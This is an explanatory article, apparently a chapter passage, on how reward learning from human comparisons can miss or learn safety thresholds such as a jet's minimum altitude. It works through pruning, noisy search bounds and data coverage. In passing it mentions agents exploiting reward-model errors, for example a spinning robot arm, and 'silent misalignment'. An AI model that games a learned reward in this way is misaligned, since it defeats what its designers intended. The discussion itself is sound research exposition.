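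Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor more accurate predictions reliably led to better agents. In the tests where the labeller made mistakes, some networks that predicted 99.5 per cent of held-out answers produced worse agents than networks that were trained on less data and predicted 98.5 per cent.

Later work has mostly tried to separate the real reason for a labeller's answer from the features that tend to accompany it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studied the problem in datasets collected in advance. In language models, the same problem appears when a reward function favours long responses or a certain style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to filter such attributes out, while *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training pairs in which only one relevant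 attribute changes at a time. For the jet, this would mean flying the same path twice, once at 55 and once at 45. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) has labellers give a reason with each answer, and reports much less confusion than with comparisons alone.

### A limit behind another limit

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown) describes a hard threshold that disappeared completely. The task was CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. Each step earns 1 if the pole is within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. An oracle compared recorded trajectories from an agent that moved at random.

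The pole usually fell long before the cart came near the position limit of 2.4. By the time a cart passed the limit, its reward was already 0 and could not fall further, so the answers contained almost no information about the limit. The learned tree had clear rules about the pole's angle but none that captured the position limit.

The problem didn't show in the agent's performance when the cart started near the centre. An agent that used the tree's rules strictly scored the full 200 points, as did an agent trained on the true reward. Kalra and Brown then started the cart between 2.35 and 2.45. Agents trained on the tree's reward averaged 8 or 9 points and agents trained on a neural network's reward averaged 21, while agents trained on the true reward averaged 172. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment", by analogy with a bug that produces no error message.

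### When the feature is missing

A program can't learn an altitude limit if nobody records altitude. It will probably use whatever features go with low flight, such as a steep downward pitch, and these will fail on a flight that descends gently. A subtler problem arises if the record gives height above sea level but the pilot judges height above the ground. Over flat country the two rise and fall together, but over hills the same recorded altitude can be safe in one flight and dangerous in another.

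To test a missing feature in the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food from the learning program. The success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent that also lacked this information but trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the task was still possible.

Even a complete record may not be enough if the threshold applies to a combination of features. A scratch counted only if the robot touched the target, had moved more than a minimum distance since its last contact, and pressed no harder than a maximum force. The program had all the measurements it needed, but more data and larger networks did not help it learn this rule. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched. The equivalent for the jet would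 be a feature that records whether altitude is below 50, but designers could add it only if they already knew the limit.

### Straight lines, ramps and steps

The kind of reward function also restricts what a program can learn. The simplest kind, a linear function, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It needs few comparisons if the true reward is also linear. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), little more than one comparison per feature can be enough in principle, if the pairs are well chosen and labellers also state how strongly they prefer one trajectory. The paper adds that in practice people usually don't know whether the reward is linear. A penalty that applies only below 50 is a step, which a linear function can't represent however many comparisons the program gets.

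The table shows how four kinds of reward function might represent the altitude penalty. The numbers are invented, but the shapes are typical.

| Learned reward at altitude | 40 | 49 | 51 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, 5 points per unit | −100 | −55 | −45 | +700 |
| Neural network, ramp from 46 to 54 | −100 | −62.5 | −37.5 | 0 |
| Differentiable tree, soft rule at 50 | −100 | −73 | −27 | 0 |
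| Reward tree, rule at 50 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

The linear function gives nearly the same reward at 49 as at 51, and it rewards the agent heavily for climbing to 200. A neural network can represent a much sharper change, but it may learn a gradual slope if there are few recorded flights near 50. An agent might then dip to 49 because it loses only 25 points compared with 51. A reward tree can put the whole drop in one place, but it has to represent gradual changes, such as the distance term, as a series of steps.

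The fast-jet results fit this pattern, though not conclusively. The trees trailed the neural networks most in the "Follow" task, where the oracle's formula was linear, and least in the landing task, where the formula had several abrupt drops. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees catch up as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear, but say that this needs more experiments because the tasks also differ in other ways.

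A differentiable decision tree, the kind that Kalra and Brown used for CartPole, is a compromise between a network and an ordinary tree. Each rule splits a step between its two branches according to a probability. For a rule about altitude $h$, the probability of the "low" branch could be

$$p_{\text{low}} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(50 - h))}$$

where $\beta$ now controls how sharp the rule is. The table uses $\beta = 1$, which sends a step at altitude 49 down the low branch with a weight of 73 per cent. At $\beta = 10$, the weight is above 99.99 per cent. Because the function has no jumps, a program can adjust all the rules and rewards together by the same gradual method that trains neural networks, instead of adding rules one by one.

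After training, the program can either keep the blend or send each step entirely down its most probable path, which restores a sharp threshold. Kalra and Brown found that sharpening reduced performance only slightly in simple tasks. In a grid of handwritten digits, where higher digits earned more reward, agents achieved 98 per cent of the best possible return with the blended reward and 95 per cent with the sharp one. Sharp rewards seemed to reduce performance more in Atari games, possibly because they gave the agent too little guidance. The sharp version is easier for a person to read, but the blended one lets an agent detect that it is nearing a limit before it crosses.

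### The price of a rule

How easily pruning removes a correct threshold from an ordinary reward tree depends on the cost of a leaf. Bewley and colleagues choose the pruned tree that minimises

$$\ell_{0\text{-}1} + 0.005 \times L$$

where $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ measures wrongly predicted answers and $L$ is the number of leaves. Their definition of $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is a plain count. On that reading, a leaf costs almost nothing, and a rule that corrects a single answer easily survives. But they also report that random guessing gives a value of 0.5, which only makes sense for a fraction, and they suggest that adjusting the cost for each task might improve performance, which it hardly could if the cost were negligible. The fraction is probably what the program used.

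With 1,000 comparisons, each wrong answer then adds 0.001. Removing a rule merges two leaves into one and saves 0.005, so a rule considered alone has to correct more than five answers to be worth keeping. A rule that corrects fewer can survive if rules below it depend on it. The altitude rule had 49 relevant comparisons, a comfortable margin even if other rules already predicted many of them correctly. If the only low flight had been the last of the 200, the altitude rule would have had five or six relevant comparisons and might have disappeared.

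A rule has to correct more than 0.5 per cent of the comparisons to survive pruning, so collecting more comparisons doesn't make the requirement easier to meet. With 10,000 comparisons, a rule has to correct more than 50. If labellers compare randomly chosen flights and fewer than about one flight in 400 goes below the limit, less than 0.5 per cent of the comparisons will be between a low flight and a high one. Pruning will then tend to remove the altitude rule however many comparisons there are, unless the designer reduces the penalty per leaf.

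The same arithmetic can also keep a wrong rule in the tree. One leaf of the 17-leaf tree contains a single step, from flight 77, at which the jet was more than 73 units from its target. The tree gives this step a high reward only because flight 77 was the eighth best of the 200. Under the experiment's schedule, that flight would have been in about ten comparisons, so a rule that only raised its return could have corrected more than five answers, which is enough to justify keeping the rule.

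## How many comparisons does theory require?

The fast-jet program learned its altitude limit from 1,000 comparisons between randomly paired flights, of which 49 supported the rule. Mathematicians have calculated how few answers a program could need with well-chosen questions, and how many it might need with no assumptions about the shape of the reward. The results range from six answers to billions, depending mainly on the starting assumptions. These figures come from calculations about idealised labellers, not experiments with people.

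### A question that tests one altitude

Suppose a program has to locate a single minimum altitude, known to be between 0 and 1,000, to within 10 units. It needs pairs of flights for which the result of the comparison depends on whether a particular altitude, say 500, is high enough.

A flight that tests whether 500 is too low needs a small advantage over the reference flight in some other respect. Without one, the two flights would be equally good if 500 is acceptable, and the labeller's answer would be arbitrary. For example, the test flight could spend one step at 500 and earn 10 more points on distance, while the reference flight stays at an altitude that is certainly high enough. With a penalty of 100 for a step below the limit, the test flight comes out 10 points ahead if 500 is acceptable and 90 points behind if it isn't. If the test altitude is varied, an error-free labeller switches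 from one flight to the other exactly at the limit.

The advantage has to be smaller than the penalty, or the labeller will pick the test flight every time. The designer also needs a simulator that can produce such flights on demand. Drago and colleagues make the same assumption in their theory and list it as a limitation.

With such pairs, the program can halve the range with each answer. If the true limit is 50, the search goes like this:

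| Altitude tested | Labeller prefers | Limit must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | test flight | 0 and 500 |
| 250 | test flight | 0 and 250 |
| 125 | test flight | 0 and 125 |
| 62.5 | test flight | 0 and 62.5 |
| 31.25 | reference flight | 31.25 and 62.5 |
| 46.875 | reference flight | 46.875 and 62.5 |

After six answers, the range is 15.6 units wide, so its midpoint is at most 7.8 units from the limit. A cautious designer who puts the cut-off at the top of the range needs a seventh answer to be sure it is no more than 10 units too high.

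Learning the limit from passive data takes more flights. If the designer fixes the test altitudes in advance and spaces them every 20 units, the program needs 49 flights and an answer about each. If the lowest points are spread uniformly at random over the range, it takes about 100 flights before the gap around the limit averages 20 units, because the limit is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. Even then, the midpoint of the gap misses the limit by more than 10 units about one time in seven, and reducing that to one time in 20 takes 150 flights.

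The difference grows with the precision required. Locating the limit within 1 unit instead of 10 takes ten times as many flights with passive data, but only nine answers instead of six when each answer halves the range.

### When one answer in five is wrong

Simple halving has no protection against mistakes, and a single early one discards the half of the range that contains the limit. If the labeller gets 20 per cent of the answers wrong, the chance that all six are right is only 26 per cent.

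Information theory gives a minimum for any method. Locating the limit within 10 units means picking one of 50 intervals, each 20 units wide, which takes log₂ 50, or 5.64, bits of information. An error-free answer provides at most one bit. If the labeller is wrong with probability $p$, an answer provides at most

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At 20 per cent, this is 0.28 bits, so the program needs at least about 20 answers on average to be nearly certain. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares the search to sending the position of the limit down a noisy line, with each answer being one use of the line. When there are very many intervals, this minimum is also enough, apart from terms that are small relative to it.

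One remedy is to ask each of the six questions several times and take the majority answer. Asking each one 13 times, for 78 answers in total, reduces the chance that any majority is wrong to about 4 per cent.

Noisy binary search needs fewer comparisons because it never rules out any part of the range. Castro and Nowak describe the method in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*. The program starts by treating every altitude as equally likely to be the limit, and tests the middle of the range, 500. If the labeller prefers the test flight, the program multiplies the probability of every altitude below 500 by 1.6 and of every altitude above 500 by 0.4. The limit now has an 80 per cent probability of being below 500. The program next tests 312.5, because the limit is equally likely to be above or below it. If the first answer was wrong, later answers will gradually move the probability back above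 500.

Burnashev and Zigangirov analysed a version of this method in 1974 that restricts the tests to a fixed grid. According to Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, the average number of answers it needs to pick one of $n$ intervals, with a probability $\delta$ of picking the wrong one, is at most

$$\frac{\log_2 n + \log_2(1/\delta) + \log_2\!\big((1-p)/p\big)}{1 - H(p)}$$

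For 50 intervals, a 5 per cent chance of failure and 20 per cent wrong answers, this is (5.64 + 4.32 + 2)/0.278, or 43 answers on average. An unlucky search takes longer. If the number of answers n is fixed in advance, Castro and Nowak bound the chance of failure by 50 × 0.9ⁿ in this case, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 66.

| Method | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Halving, no wrong answers | 6 |
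| Minimum for any method, 20% wrong | about 20 |
| Noisy binary search, 20% wrong, average | 43 |
| Noisy binary search, 20% wrong, fixed number | 66 |
| Halving with 13 repeats, 20% wrong | 78 |

The share of wrong answers also depends on how the designer builds the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 36, if the test flight has an advantage of 50, the labeller is wrong 20 per cent of the time on both sides of the limit. With an advantage of 10, the labeller is wrong 43 per cent of the time when the tested altitude is acceptable and 8 per cent of the time when it is too low, and an answer provides at most 0.22 bits. The best advantage is around half the penalty, but a designer who is still looking for the limit may have little idea how large the penalty is.

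### When answers blur near the limit

The calculations so far assume that the labeller is as reliable one unit from the limit as 400 units from it. This is true of an oracle that knows the exact altitude, because the whole penalty applies as soon as the jet goes below 50. A person who judges altitude by eye may not be able to tell 49 from 51. Suppose a labeller is right half the time at the limit, and its accuracy rises by one percentage point per unit of distance to a maximum of 80 per cent. At 10 units from the limit, the labeller is right 60 per cent of the time, and an answer provides at most 0.03 bits, about a tenth as much as at 30 units or more.

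In *Noisy binary search and its applications*, Karp and Kleinberg (2007) studied searches in which reliability varies like this. One of their examples is placing a new tennis player in an existing ranking, where matches against players of similar strength are almost coin tosses. Their algorithms look for a position where the probability of a given answer is within $\varepsilon$ of a target, such as one half. The average number of answers needed grows in proportion to $\log n/\varepsilon^2$, and Karp and Kleinberg proved that no method improves on this by more than a constant factor.

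The constant matters a lot in practice. Gretta and Price estimate that both of Karp and Kleinberg's algorithms need more answers than simple repetition unless there are more than about $10^{10^{11}}$ positions to search. Gretta and Price's own algorithm beat repetition in their simulations with 1,000 or more positions, and used less than half as many answers with a billion. The altitude example has only 50 intervals, so simple repetition may be hard to beat there.

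Stopping where labellers are nearly undecided is also a different goal from locating the limit. If labellers are nearly undecided anywhere between 40 and 60, the search may stop at 40, which is too low for an aircraft that has to stay above 50.

Castro and Nowak calculated how this blurring affects the advantage of active querying. They describe the probability $P(x)$ that the labeller calls altitude $x$ high enough, near a limit $x^*$, by

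$$\left|P(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \approx c\,|x - x^*|^{\kappa - 1}$$

If $\kappa$ (kappa) is 1, the probability jumps at the limit. If it is 2, the probability passes through one half in a straight line, and at higher values it is almost flat around the limit. Excess error is how much more often the learned cut-off mispredicts the labeller than the true limit would. With $K$ answers, the best possible excess error shrinks in proportion to $K^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-1)}$ for passive data and $K^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-2)}$ for active querying. The table shows the increase in answers needed at these rates to reduce excess error to a tenth of its value.

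| Shape near the limit | Passive data | Active querying |
|---|---|---|
| Jump (κ = 1) | 10 times as many | a fixed number of extra answers |
| Straight line (κ = 2) | 32 times | 10 times |
| Flatter (κ = 3) | 46 times | 22 times |
| Almost flat (κ = 10) | 79 times | 63 times |

Active querying helps by concentrating questions near the limit, but when answers are blurred, those questions provide the least information. Castro and Nowak think the straight-line case is probably the most common in practice, because errors in the measured features smooth out any jump. Active querying still has a clear advantage in that case.

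Excess error understates how hard it is to locate a safety limit. When answers near the limit are almost coin tosses, a misplaced cut-off adds few prediction errors. In the straight-line case, reducing the error in the limit's position to a tenth takes about 100 times as many answers with active querying and 1,000 times as many with passive data.

The active rate also assumes that the program knows something about the labeller in advance. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) points out that Castro and Nowak's improvement depends on knowing certain properties of the noise. Their method uses $\kappa$ and $c$ to decide how closely to space its tests, and a designer who has just started asking questions would have to guess both.

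Learning the limit takes more comparisons if it varies with the situation, as when a safe minimum altitude depends on speed. Castro and Nowak's method chooses several speeds, searches for the altitude limit at each, and connects the results. Ten speeds would take 60 error-free answers instead of six, and ten speeds combined with ten bank angles would take 600. If the limit can change with speed in any way that isn't too steep, a tenfold reduction in excess error takes about 10 times as many answers with active querying and 100 times as many with passive data, even when the answers change abruptly at the limit.

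### A reward function with no known shape

These searches need few comparisons because the rule is known in advance to be one cut-off in one feature. Drago and colleagues study a program that makes no assumption about how the reward in one situation relates to the reward in another. They consider problems with $S$ possible situations, $A$ possible actions and trajectories of $H$ steps, where each combination of situation, action and step has its own reward. A very crude version of the chase might have five altitude bands, five distance bands and four actions, which makes $SA$ = 100 combinations at each step.

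The goal is a reward function that puts every possible pair of trajectories in the right order, and the labeller makes no errors. If the program fixes all the comparisons in advance, it can need as many as

$$\frac{H\,SA\,(SA-1)}{2}$$

If it can choose each comparison in the light of earlier answers, the number it can need is still at least of the order of

$$H\,SA\log_2(SA)$$

where "of the order of" means up to a constant factor. For trajectories of a single step ($H$ = 1) and 100 combinations, the formulas give 4,950 and 664.

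If the comparisons are fixed in advance, the program has to include all 4,950 pairs. To order all trajectories correctly, it must at least rank the 100 combinations from best to worst. Any two combinations could be next to each other in the true ranking, say 17th and 18th. Every other combination is then better than both or worse than both, so only a direct comparison can show which of the two is better.

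With active querying, the program can infer that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z, so the task becomes sorting a list. There are 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 possible rankings, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so even a perfect method sometimes takes 525 comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, never takes more than 573. For flights of 20 steps, the two formulas give 99,000 and about 13,300 comparisons. These are minimums, because the program also has to learn how to weigh a good first step against a bad second one.

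Drago and colleagues prove that leaving out a single necessary comparison can, in the worst case, produce the largest error that the range of rewards allows. If the answers fit both orders of two neighbours, the program may put them the wrong way round, even when one has almost the highest possible reward and the other almost the lowest.

This would rule out the fast-jet result if it applied directly, since 1,000 random comparisons could never rank every combination of 30 continuous features. The best tree succeeded because it divided all possible steps into just 17 groups, so evidence about one low flight also applied to other low flights. Drago and colleagues' program, by contrast, treats altitudes 45 and 46 as unrelated. To rank 100 altitude bands, it would need at least 525 well-chosen comparisons, while a program designed to find a single limit could find it with seven.

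### Measuring rewards from noisy answers

If the labeller makes mistakes, the number of answers needed for a ranking depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose 20 per cent of answers are wrong, however similar the two options are. The information-theoretic minimum for ranking 100 combinations reliably is then 525/0.278, or about 1,900 answers. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) analyses the natural approach of adding items to the ranking one at a time and finding each one's place by noisy binary search. Its formula for long lists gives a minimum of about 3,500 answers for this approach, and it shows that other ways of sorting can need fewer.

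Under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes also help measure the rewards. If the program could learn the exact probability of each answer, 99 comparisons would be enough for 100 combinations. The program would arrange the combinations in a chain and compare each with the next, and each probability would give the exact difference between two neighbouring rewards.

In reality, the program has to estimate each probability by asking the same question many times. Drago and colleagues prove that, for rewards that aren't too large, it is enough for the total number of answers to be of the order of

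$$\frac{S^4A^4H\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2V^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error that the designer will accept in the rewards, $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it, and $V$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the comparisons in the chain, where $p$ is now the probability that the labeller picks the first option. $V$ can't exceed 1/4, which it reaches when every comparison is a coin toss.

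The proof includes an exact version of this bound. For 100 combinations, one step, an error of one temperature unit and a 5 per cent chance of failure, it comes to about 70 billion answers, even with the best possible value of $V$. That many answers would be enough, but probably far more than necessary. In the researchers' simulations, agents performed almost perfectly even when the permitted error was large. For example, in problems with three situations and three actions, a setting that allowed an error of 7.5 led to an average return of 17.85, compared with a best possible 17.88.

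Because of the dependence on $V$, comparisons between nearly equal options are the most useful for measuring rewards. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive and consider it a possible drawback of the Bradley-Terry model. To measure the altitude penalty, the program should compare a high step with a low step that is about equally bad for another reason, such as being 100 units further from the ideal distance.

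If nothing else is nearly as bad as crossing the limit, one comparison in the chain has to span the whole drop. With a penalty of 500 and a temperature of 50, $V$ falls to about 1 in 22,000, and the bound becomes about 30 million times larger than at $V$ = 1/4. The bound is for measuring the size of the penalty, but a few answers would show that low flight is much worse.

### Linear rewards and the rare low flight

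Most practical methods assume that the reward function has a particular form. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes a linear reward function with $d$ known features and a Bradley-Terry labeller who compares pairs from a fixed dataset. Such a reward function could represent the altitude limit only if one of the features already marked it.

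Let $w$ be the true weights, $\hat{w}$ the ones that best fit the answers, and $x_i$ the difference between the features of the two trajectories in comparison $i$. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big((\hat{w}-w)\cdot x_i\big)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 K}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The left side is the average squared error in the predicted difference in return. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the right side, and the number of possible situations doesn't appear in it. A designer who didn't know the altitude limit could add a feature for each of 100 altitude bands to the 30 features of the chase, and the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee would only increase about fourfold.

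The factor $\gamma$ (gamma) causes the same problem as $V$ because it shrinks exponentially as the largest possible reward grows. Drago and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that tries to avoid this dependence by choosing comparisons in sequence. They add that most existing guarantees for sequential methods cover single decisions, and that those for longer behaviour cover only the Bradley-Terry model.

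A learned reward function can have a low average error even if it misses a safety limit entirely. Suppose that one comparison in 1,000 is between a flight with a single step below 50 and a flight with none, and that the true penalty is 100. A function that omits the penalty but is otherwise perfect has a squared error of 10,000 on that comparison and 0 on the other 999. Its average squared error is 10, the same as that of a function that is wrong by about 3 points on every comparison. In a task where returns vary by hundreds of points, both functions would look very accurate by this measure.

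To be sure of getting the penalty right to within 50 points, the program would have to bring the average squared error below 2.5. Rarer low flights require a lower average and proportionally more comparisons. If one comparison in ten involved a low step, a hundredth as many comparisons would give the same assurance. If no trajectory crosses the limit, the weight of the low-altitude feature has no effect on the left side of the formula, so the guarantee does not limit the error in that weight at any $K$.

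A small average error also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent can exploit mistakes about things that labellers rarely compared, as the spinning robot arm did. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that acts on the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has.

Zhu and colleagues' solution is a pessimistic agent. It considers all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the answers, rates each way of behaving by the weights least favourable to it, and picks the behaviour with the best rating. In the four-action problem, its loss shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The general guarantee depends mainly on how well the data cover good behaviour, so the agent doesn't need many examples of bad behaviour. A jet controlled by a pessimistic agent could avoid low altitudes because few flights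 went there, without the agent having learned the limit. It would also avoid safe altitudes missing from the data. Zhu and colleagues say their exact method may not be directly usable with neural networks, for which researchers use approximations such as keeping the agent close to its original behaviour.

The pessimistic agent's guarantee, like the regret ratio in the fast-jet experiment, is about average return, so it could hold even if the agent occasionally broke the limit.

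## Why does the number of trajectories matter separately?

Comparisons rank the trajectories in a dataset, and once the ranking is complete, more answers from an error-free labeller add no information. Merge sort can rank 50 flights with at most 237 of the 1,225 possible comparisons, and the program can predict the answers to the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 988. If the labeller makes mistakes, extra answers still help by correcting the ranking and improving the estimates of how far apart the flights are, but they can't add an altitude that no flight visited.

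### The chance of never seeing a crossing

If each flight has a probability $q$ of going below the limit, independently of the others, the chance that none of $N$ flights does so is

$$(1-q)^N$$

If 2 per cent of flights cross the limit, the chance of seeing no crossing is 36 per cent in 50 flights and 1.8 per cent in 200. It takes 149 flights to bring that chance below 5 per cent. For other small crossing rates $q$, the number of flights needed is about $3/q$.

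| Flights that cross | No crossing in 50 | No crossing in 200 | No crossing in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 1.8% | almost never |
| 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A rate of 2 per cent is close to that of the fast-jet run, where four of the 200 flights reached the tree's low-altitude leaf. But flights by the same agent tend to resemble each other, so the chance of seeing no crossing is higher than the formula gives. If half of all agents cross the limit in 4 per cent of their flights and the other half never do, the average rate is still 2 per cent, but 200 flights by one agent contain no crossing about half the time.

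The formula doesn't include the number of comparisons, $K$, which determines how many answers concern the limit, on average. When the program pairs flights at random, the probability that a comparison is between a flight that crossed the limit and one that didn't is $2q(1-q)$, or 3.9 per cent here. A thousand comparisons therefore include about 39 of these on average, whether they cover 50 flights or 200. But with 50 flights there is a 36 per cent chance of getting none, and an average of 62 otherwise, while with 200 flights there are nearly always some.

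### Detecting a limit and locating it

A single low flight that keeps losing its comparisons is a sign that there may be a limit, but locating the limit depends on the gap between the nearest flights on either side. Suppose that 2 per cent of flights have lowest points spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the other 98 per cent between 50 and 500. If the program uses only these lowest points, typical results look like this:

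| Flights | Flights below 50 | Highest of these | Lowest of the others | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 25 | 59 | 42 |
| 200 | 4 | 40 | 52.3 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 47.6 | 50.5 | 49 |

Low flights are rare, so most of the gap lies below the true limit. A program that puts its cut-off at the midpoint will therefore usually put it too low, which is dangerous. A cautious designer who uses the top of the gap instead would get 52.3 from 200 flights. This method needs a few low flights to show that the limit exists, but its precision comes from safe flights that pass just above the limit.

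Where the flights' lowest points fall can matter more than the number of flights. If a designer could spread the lowest points of 50 flights between 40 and 60, the gap would average about 0.8 units, whereas a thousand ordinary flights leave a gap of about 3.

### A better agent produces less evidence

In online learning, the agent produces the flights that the labeller compares, as in the fast-jet experiment. Once the reward tree gives low altitudes a low reward, the agent avoids them, and the labeller sees few new flights below the limit. The cut-off learned from the early flights then tends to stay the same.

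This affects a cut-off that is too low differently from one that is too high. If the learned cut-off is 45 and the agent benefits from flying low, it will fly at 47 and lose comparisons, which gives the program evidence to raise the cut-off. This correction requires some violations, which are acceptable only in a simulator. If the learned cut-off is 60, the agent stays out of the range from 50 to 60, so the labeller never sees a flight there to approve. Online learning therefore tends to correct dangerous errors and preserve cautious ones. If the task gives the agent no reason to fly low, both kinds of error can persist.

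The fast-jet run shows some signs of this. If low flights had been equally likely throughout the run, there would have been about a 0.4 per cent chance of all four flights in the low-altitude leaf coming among the first 50. Some evidence still came later, because flight 191 also went below an altitude of 50. The trained agent flew narrowly above the limit, so it probably kept producing flights on the safe side.

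A designer can slow the decline by making the agent explore. Bewley and colleagues' planner samples 20 possible sequences of actions, shifts towards the best five, and repeats this ten times before each step. Narrowing the search more slowly makes the agent try more varied behaviour, some of which the labeller may prefer, instead of only what the current tree rates highly. The researchers consider this balance especially crucial while the reward function is still being learned. They also found that extending the existing tree after each flight kept poor early rules in place, so their program regrows the tree from scratch. A cut-off can then move to fit new evidence, but only if there are new flights near it.

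### Coverage in theory

In offline learning, the program has a fixed dataset and can't collect more. Coverage is theorists' term for how well the dataset represents the behaviour that matters. They usually measure it for a particular policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard definition, which divides how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the best policy by how often it occurs in the data, and takes the largest ratio. If a situation takes up 10 per cent of the best policy's time but only 1 per cent of the data, the largest ratio is at least 10.

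When the program can see the rewards, a number of samples proportional to this ratio is enough. If the best policy does something that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite, and no method can guarantee better results than the policy that produced the data.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for comparisons. Their program is pessimistic in the same way as Zhu and colleagues' agent, but it also works in theory with reward functions that aren't linear, such as neural networks. With high probability, the policy it chooses falls short of a given target policy by at most

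$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,C^2\kappa^2\log(M/\delta)}{K}}$$

where $c$ is a constant, $M$ measures how many different reward functions the program considers, $\delta$ is the chance of failure, and $\kappa$ is large if some answers are almost certain in advance. $C$ measures coverage. It is large if some wrong reward function is nearly right about the pairs in the data but badly underrates the target policy. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and so does doubling $C$.

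The result doesn't separate $K$ from $N$, because each comparison uses two new trajectories. Like Zhu and colleagues' guarantee, the result can hold even if the data has no flights below the limit. If the target policy always stays above 50, a reward function without the altitude penalty rates it correctly, so the omission doesn't increase $C$.

Covering whole flights is much harder than covering single steps. If a good policy is twice as likely to choose each action in a particular 20-step flight as the policy that produced the data, the ratio is 2 per step but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the whole flight. Zhan and colleagues proved that good coverage of single steps is not enough in the worst case, even if the reward is a sum over steps. Some of the shortfall remains however many comparisons there are.

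In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) reached a more encouraging result. They found that coverage of single steps is enough when the same policy produces both trajectories in every pair. The number of comparisons their method needs grows with the fourth power of the trajectory's length, so doubling the length requires 16 times as many. Zhan and colleagues allow the two trajectories to come from different sources, which may explain why their result differs.

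Ren and Xie also found a case in which good coverage hardly helps. In their example, a trajectory succeeds only if every step is right, and the program learns only whether it succeeded. A typical trajectory gets about half the steps right, so almost all of them fail and the labels contain almost no information. For 20 steps, any method may need more than 262,000 trajectories to bring the expected shortfall in the success rate below one eighth. The proof covers success labels, not comparisons. A minimum altitude is usually easier to learn because most flights respect it, so the few failures stand out. A strict limit that the available flights almost always break would be closer to Ren and Xie's example.

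### Flights that never happen

A dangerous flight in a simulator does no harm. Bewley and colleagues trained their planner's model of the aircraft on 100,000 steps of random flying, which the oracle never compared. If some of those steps went below 50, showing them to the oracle would have been an easy way to get more evidence about the limit.

If no simulator is available, a program can learn a model of the environment from recorded data and generate flights in that model. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that finds a set of policies that could be the best. It then picks the two for which the labeller's preference is most uncertain, runs both in the learned model, and asks for a comparison. The method avoids situations far from the recorded data, where the model could be wrong. If the recorded flights all stayed well above the limit, the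 method would probably not generate flights near the limit.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier method of this kind, ReQueST. ReQueST learns how the environment responds to actions, then makes up trajectories for a person to judge. The person can point out an unsafe situation before any agent has entered it.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tests the approach further and describes what it needs. There must be enough safe recordings to learn the model from, and people must be able to recognise unsafe situations. For aerobatics, the recordings would have to include the manoeuvres themselves, because ordinary exploration would not be enough. The method also relies to some extent on situations that are nearly unsafe. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from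 safe to unsafe almost instantly, so safe recordings show little of what happens in between.

A minimum altitude suits the method better than the cup does. A jet handles much the same at an altitude of 48 as at 52, so a model learned from safe flights should also predict slightly lower flights well. It would predict a collision with the ground less reliably, because the motion changes abruptly there.

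### Learning a limit from safe demonstrations

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons, without anyone breaking the constraints or judging a flight. Their method assumes that the reward function is known and that the expert earns as much reward as possible without breaking the constraint.

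If an expert passes up reward, there must be a reason. Suppose a pilot stays at 52 although flying at 45 would bring the jet closer to its ideal distance. The known reward function gives a higher reward for flying at 45, so something must forbid it.

The program first learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations. It then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations, randomly alters the expert's actions, and predicts what would have happened. It keeps the altered versions whose predicted reward, including an estimate of later reward, is higher than the expert's. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert's behaviour is the best possible and the predictions are exact, every version kept must break the constraint somewhere. A neural network then learns to distinguish these versions from the expert's steps. A second part of the training uses the mathematical conditions for a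 best solution under a constraint, which imply that where the expert could still gain by going further, the constraint must be what stops it.

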